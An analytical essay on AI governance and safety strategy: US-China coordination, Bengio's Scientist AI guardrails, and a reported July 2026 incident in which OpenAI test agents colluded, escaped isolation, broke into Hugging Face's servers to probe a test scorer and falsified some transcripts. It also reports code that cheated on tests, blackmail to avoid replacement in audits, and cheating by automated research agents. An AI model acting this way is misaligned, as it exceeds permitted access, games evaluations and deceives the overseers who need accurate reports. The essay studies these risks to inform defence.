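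On 16 November Washington tightened the one restriction it already enforces, moving to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but Bessent said it had ordered few while trying to build its own industry. The rules may slow Chinese developers, but they don't limit American agents, and they use up leverage that a joint agreement might need later.

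Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such restrictions would come closer to limiting agency than anything the two governments have agreed, though Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cautioned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Xi has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies. If that community published strong models, many more people could turn one into an agent.

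The follow-up to September has been slow. Kanchwala reported on 3 December that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a further meeting on AI risks in Shenzhen, and that the status of the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear. The next opportunity is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump's Doral resort in Miami (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026), where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has suggested that the two countries could start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they have to report.

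## Protection against an actor who builds agents anyway

People who forgo agents have to expect that somebody else will run them, because no agreement against it is in force and inspectors could miss small projects even if one were. The strategy of avoiding agents needs full compliance only if a single defector could do intolerable harm. If those who comply can limit the damage, the strategy can still work despite a few defectors.

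Bengio proposes using trustworthy non-agentic AI for protection. It can serve as a guardrail that estimates how much harm an agent's proposed actions would do and blocks the dangerous ones, but only if the agent's builder installs it. Researchers can also use it to develop defences faster, such as software repairs and vaccines. People who refrain from building agents can adopt these defences themselves.

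### A guardrail for careful builders

Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe how Scientist AI would act as a guardrail by checking another system's proposed actions. It would work out the plausible meanings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an action would break the rule under at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is too high. Suppose a hospital tells an agent not to disrupt patient care, and the agent proposes restarting a server, which would make records unavailable for two minutes. If the rule could plausibly cover short interruptions, the guardrail would stop the agent or ask a person.

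The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues compares acting with doing nothing. Let p be the predicted probability of harm if the action goes ahead, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. The guardrail blocks the action when

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a limit that people set. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes a software patch, which might repair a flaw but might also interrupt an essential service. Suppose the chance of an interruption is 0.1% without the patch and 1% with it. The left side is then 2.3, and a guardrail with α set at 1 blocks the patch. If the service is already failing, and the patch raises the chance from 20% to 21%, the left side is only 0.06 and the guardrail allows it.

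Limiting the risk of each action to a low level doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If a guardrail let through 10,000 actions that each had an independent 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. The guardrail would therefore have to assess whole plans as well as single steps.

A guardrail also needs an accurate account of what the agent is doing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. Lu and Bengio propose a separate monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent can't alter them. They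 treat the predictor as one of several layers of protection. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers still need to find out whether a guardrail could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

Even a careful builder may run agents without its usual guardrails. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on the company's commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe, a claim METR did not check. But OpenAI had run the tests with weaker safeguards to measure what its models could do.

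A determined defector would leave the guardrail out. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself". A guardrail can therefore reduce accidents among builders who want to avoid them, which may be most builders, but it can't protect anyone from a builder who doesn't care.

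### Defences that those who refrain can install

A potential victim can put similar checks at the points where a defector's agents would reach it. Bengio has proposed monitors that reject dangerous inputs to AI agents as well as dangerous outputs, and the same idea could work for other services. A company that makes DNA to order could use a predictor to estimate how likely it is that a requested sequence would make a virus more dangerous. The defector couldn't switch this check off, but its agents could look for a supplier without one.

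Non-agentic AI could also make targets harder to attack. It could estimate which parts of a program probably contain flaws and whether a proposed repair would work. People would then install the repair. For medical research, Bengio and colleagues suggest that systems specialised in one field of science may often be enough. Developers could train them on the outputs of a more powerful non-agentic system, giving each laboratory the knowledge it needed without a general system of its own.

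Vaccine trials take months, so governments would also need defences that are ready before an attack. Stockpiled masks and better ventilation, for example, would help against many airborne diseases.

A full Scientist AI would need far more money than its developers have. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the April interview, but training a predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Canada and Germany's later award covers only a fraction of that. Until a full Scientist AI is built, Bengio and colleagues propose adapting existing language models as guardrails. But these models were trained to imitate people, so they may deceive their users, which Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

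### When people are too slow

The main objection to this plan is that a defender who waits for a person to decide will lose to an agent that doesn't. Defenders succeed only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time the attack needs

Suppose an intruder needs two hours to get from one computer to a company's main database. The company's software detects the intruder after five minutes, but the person on call takes three hours to respond. The company loses the data, and even instant detection wouldn't have prevented that. If the software could automatically disconnect the computer within a minute, the attack would fail.

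Such software acts without a person, but it isn't a general agent. It makes one kind of decision and has one response, so even the ban on long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues proposed would allow it. An agreement to forgo powerful agents could permit many such automatic defences, including programs that block suspicious payments or freeze a stolen account.

These narrow defences are easier to fool than a person or a general agent. An attacker's agents could try thousands of variations until they found one the software missed. They could also set off false alarms to make a hospital's defences disconnect its own computers. People, working at human speed, would have to keep updating the software.

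The other reply is that those who comply may have far more compute. A hidden cluster of 1,450 chips has only 1% as many as one data centre with 145,000. The value of this advantage depends on how many weaknesses remain when the defector starts. Suppose both sides search the same software for flaws, and defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it. If every chip is equally good at searching, a defector with 5% of the compute has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw first. If its agents search ten times as fast per chip, because they don't wait for people, the chance is

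(10 × 5) / (10 × 5 + 95) ≈ 34%

The defector's chance of finding at least one of several flaws first follows the same formula as the chance of at least one defection among several actors:

| Flaws left when the defector starts | Equal search speed per chip | Agents ten times as fast per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 99% |
| 1 | 5% | 34% |

When 100 flaws remain, 19 times as much compute hardly helps the defenders, because the defector needs only one. Their advantage matters much more once they have repaired most of the flaws. Every year before the first serious defection is therefore valuable, provided defenders use it to make repairs.

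The calculation makes assumptions that favour defenders. Many organisations install patches late, and a victim can use only the computers and staff available on the day of an attack, however much compute its allies own. A defector can also choose the least protected target.

How much protection is enough depends on whether people can undo the damage. Suppose defences stop 99% of attacks and a defector makes 100 independent attempts. On average, one attack gets through. If it steals passwords, the owner can replace them, and the defences have prevented 99% of the losses. If one success would release a pandemic virus, the same defences leave a 63% chance of a release that nobody can reverse.

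Avoiding AI agents could still work despite a few defectors who have little compute and whose attacks are slow or reversible. It would probably fail against a defector who had a large share of the world's compute, or who needed to succeed only once to cause permanent harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how a third party fares when somebody else's agents get out of control. OpenAI had not promised to forgo agents and did not order the attack. But Hugging Face was in the position of a country that refrains, since it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. These dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

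| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission, but the company doesn't recognise the wider risk |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| Early in the week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and responds |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
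| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. A language model that Hugging Face used to sort its security alerts flagged the intrusion. OpenAI's own alert came three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

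The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and advise its users to change their access tokens. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, said in November that nobody had stolen critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. OpenAI's agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and into OpenAI's own research systems.

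The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some agents joined in even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

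Hugging Face's response is some evidence that defensive AI is useful. The company used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It described these models as analysis agents, so a strict ban on agents might have forbidden them. But they were reading and sorting a log, and a fixed program that passed each entry to a non-agentic model could probably do much of the same work.

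Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and blocked its requests. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A ban on publishing capable models would make it harder for small groups to build agents, but it could have left Hugging Face without this tool. Providers would need a quick way to recognise defenders and give them access during an attack.

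The fast analysis came after the agents had spent a weekend inside several of the company's clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. It isn't clear that the company could have stopped a longer attack. METR reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why so many ended then.

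SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker used familiar techniques, though with new speed and autonomy. If so, well-known precautions would help against similar attacks, and non-agentic AI could help more organisations adopt them. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security controls alone would not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

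The attack was also a mild test, because the agents had escaped from a developer that cooperated afterwards. OpenAI notified Hugging Face, isolated the model mainly responsible and gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts. Even then, the investigators had only six days on site. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without an explanation in the text.

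A secret defector would provide none of this help. Hugging Face could tell that autonomous agents had attacked it, but not whose they were or which model they used. Without OpenAI's admission, it might still not know, and a government can't punish a violator it can't identify. A defector could also instruct its agents to destroy data or blackmail the victim, whereas OpenAI's agents were looking for information about a test.

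A small defector might have fewer and less capable agents than OpenAI. That is some comfort for now, but OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### If defence itself needs agents

Bengio and colleagues concede that people may eventually need a safe agentic superintelligence to defend humanity against a rogue one. They would use Scientist AI to investigate whether such a system is possible and how to build it, rather than an untrusted agent, which might sabotage the research, for example by writing code with weaknesses that people couldn't detect.

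On this view, forgoing agents gains time but is not a permanent solution. It works only if the research finishes before a defector builds a superintelligent agent. If the defector is faster, those who complied would have to rely on non-agentic defences or rush to build agents they didn't know how to make safe.

Bengio's plan for an agentic Scientist AI might shorten the wait. The system would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio told Wiblin that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could support similar guarantees for this agent, but the published argument doesn't cover the agent.

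A treaty could allow a few supervised agents for defence, perhaps run jointly by several countries. That would make inspection harder, because an agent that can find flaws to repair them can also find them for an attack.

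## Is coordination more tractable than solving alignment?

Coordination and alignment both require people to develop something they don't yet have, and then require other people to go along with it. A comparison is unfair to coordination if it sets a treaty that governments might break against a technical solution that every builder uses, and unfair to alignment if it sets today's alignment methods against a treaty that everyone keeps.

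### What each strategy needs

| | Avoiding agents | Aligning agents |
|---|---|---|
| What people must develop | Useful AI without goals of its own, and a testable definition of a forbidden agent | A method that still works when agents are more capable than the people checking them |
| Who must take part | Everyone able to build a dangerous agent | Everyone able to build a dangerous agent |
| For how long | As long as agents stay dangerous | As long as an unaligned agent would be dangerous |
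| What a defector gains | Everything that agents can do | The time and money that safety would have cost |
| What success leaves open | Misuse of permitted systems | Misuse of obedient agents |

If one company solves alignment and its rival ignores the solution, the rival's agents are as dangerous as before. So even with a solution, companies need some coordination whenever safety slows development or costs money. If they instead coordinate to avoid building powerful agents, someone will still have to solve alignment eventually, unless people are willing to forgo those agents forever.

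Solving alignment also wouldn't stop people with bad intentions, because an aligned agent does what its user wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the use of aligned AI to seize world power as a separate catastrophic risk. They also describe a slower danger, in which competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to obedient systems until nobody is really in charge. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that he now thinks an AI-driven dictatorship is probably more likely than a loss of control, because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. A ban on agents would do more than alignment to prevent such a dictatorship, because a would-be dictator would have no AI agents to work for them, but it would not stop someone from asking a permitted predictor how to make a weapon.

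### Alignment has defectors too

A builder who has a working alignment method still has to decide to use it. Suppose the method costs K, in money or lost time, and reduces the chance of disaster from r to r′. If L is what the builder loses in a disaster, using the method pays when

K < (r − r′) × L

In the two-government game, L was 400 and working agents were worth 100. A government that expects the method to cut its risk from 10% to 1% would give up as much as 36 to use it. A government that thinks its agents are already fairly safe, and expects the method to cut its risk from 2% to 0.2%, would give up only 7.2. As with a ban, the builder who is least worried has the most reason to defect.

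However, the temptation to skip a safety step is usually smaller than the temptation to break a ban, because skipping the step only avoids the burden it adds, while breaking a ban gains everything agents can do. No one has a selfish reason to skip a method that adds no burden or makes agents more useful. A method that adds little burden could spread without a treaty, but one that adds a lot probably couldn't.

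Switching to a new training method may be risky for a company even if the method costs no more to run. Bengio said that training Scientist AI need not cost more than training current models and might produce more capable ones. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, he would expect companies to be putting more money into it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies focus entirely on small changes to their current methods because they are fighting to survive. Wiblin pointed out that if a leading company moved a fifth of its staff to the idea and it failed, the company would fall behind its main competitor.

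Amodei thinks competition can also promote safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt and visible to recruits. It would have little effect on a secret military project. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is less hopeful. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

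A working alignment method also would not stop someone who wants a harmful agent. If simple training can improve a model's behaviour, it can also be used to ruin that behaviour. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and is among the field's more optimistic researchers, warns in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

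### The comparison with invented numbers

Suppose an agreement to forgo agents has to last 20 years, with a 3% chance of a serious defection each year. Suppose also that researchers have a 50% chance of solving alignment in time and that, if they do, there is an 80% chance that every builder of dangerous agents adopts the solution. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

avoidance succeeds: 0.97^20 ≈ 54%

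alignment succeeds: 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

Avoidance comes out ahead, but changing a single assumption can reverse the order:

| Change | Avoidance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 40% |
| 1% chance of serious defection each year | 82% | 40% |
| 5% chance of serious defection each year | 36% | 40% |
| Agreement has to last 40 years | 30% | 40% |
| 70% chance of solving alignment | 54% | 56% |

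If each actor defected as rarely as capable states have built nuclear weapons since 1970, about 17 actors would produce a 3% yearly chance of at least one defection, while five would produce slightly less than 1%. The case for avoiding agents is therefore much stronger when they need a huge data centre than when anyone can make them from a published model.

The calculation favours avoidance by assuming that the permitted systems are safe. If developers had only an 80% chance of making a capable predictor without hidden goals, avoidance would succeed about 44% of the time. The calculation also makes both strategies look worse than they may be, because it treats every failure as total. Defences might contain a small defector, and one careless builder among many might do only limited damage. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious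 ones.

### What a temporary agreement could add

People can also use one strategy to help the other. Suppose the 50% chance of solving alignment reflects five years of research, and that every further five years would halve the remaining chance of failure. An agreement that added five years would then raise the chance of a solution to 75%. With a 3% yearly risk of breakdown, the agreement has an 86% chance of lasting that long. If it breaks down, assume that the extra time was worth nothing. With 80% adoption, the chance of success is

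0.8 × (0.86 × 0.75 + 0.14 × 0.5) ≈ 57%

This is better than either alignment alone or a 20-year ban under the original assumptions. Ten extra years would raise the chance of success to 62%. Adoption then becomes the main obstacle, because even if a solution were certain to be found, the chance of success would be only 80%. The inspectors who enforced the temporary agreement might help by checking that builders use the solution. If they raised the chance of universal adoption to 95%, the ten-year agreement would succeed 74% of the time.

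The benefit depends on whether alignment research can continue during the agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present the argument that it can't continue at full speed. Researchers need capable systems to study, since results from weak ones may not carry over, and they hope to use capable systems as assistants. *AI Alignment is the Default*, a blog post, goes further and claims that alignment research is capabilities research and that nobody will find anything deep without contact with the systems. If research went at half speed during the five-year agreement, the result would fall from 57% to 50%. If it stopped altogether, the agreement would bring no benefit.

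Amodei accepts that this objection was right in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models have enough of these problems for researchers to study, so extra time would now be useful.

His argument supports a capability ceiling better than a complete ban on agents, because under a ceiling researchers could still study today's agents, including how they deceive their overseers. A complete ban would deprive researchers of the systems they most need to understand, unless the agreement exempted supervised experiments.

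### How much time is enough

Amodei's aim in September 2026 was to gain a year or two while keeping the United States and its allies ahead of China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports chip export controls, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down.

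That lead is shorter than the time he wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not copy American companies' proven methods or learn from their finished models. ChinaTalk calls this kind of following "drafting," after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader.

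Drafting makes a slowdown less costly than it looks. Suppose the American frontier slows by 12 months and this also slows China by a share f of that time. A lead of 6.5 months then becomes

6.5 − 12 × (1 − f)

months. The United States stays ahead if f is more than about 46%. For a slowdown of 24 months, f would have to be more than about 73%. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute or automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Delaying only the public release of models might preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from, but it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the American laboratories.

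*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that the more important US advantage is in hardware. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and expects this to matter more as AI systems do more of the research. He considers several ways the advantage could fail, including a breakdown of export controls and China pooling its chips while American companies compete with each other.

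These arguments make a short slowdown by one country more credible, but they support Amodei's plan only if a short slowdown is enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, says it isn't, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would let American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

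According to Lifland's modelling, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants before a new model helps to develop the next would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland stresses that these are medians with high uncertainty and thinks the last figure is slightly too low. But if they are roughly right, a waiting period alone would gain less than half of the shortest delay Amodei hopes for.

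Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has put numbers on the value of time. In Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, he describes five levels of effort:

| Plan | Time or effort available for safety |
|---|---|
| A | About ten years, through strong international cooperation |
| B | One to three years, secured by the US government |
| C | Two to nine months, from a leading company's own lead |
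| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort |

He estimates that the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgments, but they imply that coordination and alignment research are most valuable together. He nevertheless recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D. Governments may be unlikely to make an agreement even if it would help a lot, so someone who values Plan A highly can still reasonably spend most of their time preparing for its absence.

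Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has described a long agreement in more detail in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of work on alignment. The decade still brings upheaval, with only 8% of Americans doing paid work by the mid-2030s. Countries would accept such an agreement more readily than a complete ban on agents because they would keep most of the economic gains. But keeping those gains means keeping very capable systems, which a country that broke the agreement could build on.

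### The case for halting first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), favour an international halt. They admit that a halt would be hard but think solving alignment in time would be harder. On the book's website, they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and so can't make them docile just by wanting to. Their example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. Users reported that it also hid this code in other files. Neither the users nor Anthropic's engineers wanted it to cheat, but training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed.

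One strength of the case for a halt is that governments have done similar work before. They have counted dangerous materials, inspected factories and punished violators, whereas no one knows what a solution to alignment for superintelligence would look like. Governments can also repair some failures of a halt, for example by closing a hidden data centre if inspectors find it early enough, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody able to try again.

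The case that coordination is more tractable is weaker if a halt has to last a long time. Researchers at MIRI think it might have to last decades. At the 3% yearly risk of failure used in the illustration, a halt would have only a 30% chance of lasting 40 years. Cutting the yearly risk to 1% would raise that chance to 67%, but would require strict control of chips, research and published models. A ban on all capable agents would also be harder to inspect than a halt on superintelligence.

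Bengio wants both a technical solution and an agreement. He told Wiblin that technical safety is "not sufficient", because people could still remove an AI system's safeguards or use it to dominate others. He proposes a coalition of countries, initially democracies, that would develop advanced AI safely, promise never to use it to dominate anyone and share the benefits. He thinks a diverse coalition would be harder for one bad leader to capture than a single government or company. The coalition could also pay for a full-scale Scientist AI.

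The main practical objection is that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches at once. His argument supports funding the research but doesn't make it faster. A delay would give his technical programme the time it lacks, though the democracies would still need China to slow down or fall further behind. The delay could include his most urgent request, that companies not let AI systems they don't trust design the next generation.

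### If alignment is already going well

Some researchers think alignment has turned out easier than expected. If so, a ban would give up a great deal for little gain in safety. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment research. His essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that models learn what people consider good from human text, and that further training easily pushes them towards good behaviour.

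Garriga-Alonso relies partly on an experiment in which a simulated trading agent, under heavy pressure from its colleagues, traded illegally on inside information. He thinks it inferred that they wanted the trade. Misconduct fell to almost zero when the experimenters' instructions clearly discouraged such behaviour, and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. In another experiment, researchers built a lie detector from a model's internal activity and rewarded the model for passing it, which reduced lying from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso also points out that models write out much of their reasoning, which has not shown them planning to take over the world.

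David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, changed his mind in a similar way. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

Optimism of this kind would make an agreement to forgo agents harder to keep. In the simple two-government game, a 50% chance of disaster deters a lone builder if a disaster is at least as bad as winning is good. At 5%, the disaster has to be at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. Dalrymple's figure is for extinction from AI in general, not from one project, but a lower estimate would still weaken deterrence. Good news about alignment reduces both the need for a ban and builders' willingness to accept one. If the news is wrong, builders will be less cautious while the risk is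 still high.

Other critics think a pause would be unenforceable, whatever the state of alignment. *AI Alignment is the Default* argues that countries are unlikely to cooperate and that reckless companies would catch up if careful ones slowed down. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an online debate, one participant argues that a pause would be unlikely to last and would create destructive incentives. The record of past treaties partly supports these doubts, but it doesn't show that competition would produce safe agents. If restraint fails because builders care too much about winning, they may also neglect expensive safety work.

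The optimists' evidence comes mostly from models that people can still supervise. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers are working "on easy mode" because they can understand what their models produce. Once they can't, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can read or fully trust. He regards aligning superintelligence as unsolved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but treats the larger problem as unsolved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes.

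### Fixing the failures that researchers can measure

Leike's optimism is based on automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model, for example by telling it that it will be shut down unless it harms someone, and a second system judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025. Researchers prepared a modest amount of extra training material to stop models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, to avoid being replaced. From September 2025, the rate of such actions fell to essentially zero.

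In a later review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that such audits, done before release, had missed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common in its models over time, so the incidents don't mean that alignment is getting worse. But a company that learns of a fault after release can correct it only if the agent hasn't yet done irreversible harm. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of September 2026, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

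AI systems may be able to speed up finding and fixing such faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small language model for about 30 minutes and used the results to decide what to try next.

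The researchers measured success as the share of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time and training raises this to 94%, the method has closed 85% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving one kind of honesty and ignoring the others. The researchers used a separate test, which the agents never saw, to check whether the improvement was real.

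On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced researchers closed 20%. Across all ten problems, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The comparison with people overstates the agents' advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

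In the experiment most relevant to future agents, Anthropic asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to repair a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The method used just over 2,000 training examples, which made it about 15,000 times as efficient as the company's normal procedure. If such results carry over to more dangerous systems, they would reduce alignment's defection problem, because a builder has little reason to skip a step that requires almost no resources.

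There are good reasons to doubt that the improvements will carry over. The study covered failures that researchers can already measure, in models that people can understand. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers turn models into capable agents. A far more capable agent might also recognise the tests and pass them without having changed its goals.

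A monitor checked about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most attempts because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. A fixed test decided whether each method worked in this study, which limited how much a dishonest agent could mislead people. An agent could mislead people much more easily in research where they must judge an argument they can't check.

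Leike hopes to avoid that problem by going one step at a time. He thinks people only have to build an AI researcher that they can trust and that is about as good at alignment as they are, rather than align superintelligence themselves. The AI researcher can then work out the next step, and people could check its work because it would still be at a human level.

A commenter on his essay objected that human science corrects itself partly because different researchers make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model might all make the same mistakes, in small judgments throughout the work. The August study offers some support for this worry. When the agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. That did no harm there, because the technique worked and the researchers had tests to show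 it. Chen and colleagues also found no link between the variety of the agents' ideas and their results. But if the shared idea were wrong and no test could reveal it, adding more agents would produce more research without making the mistake easier to find.
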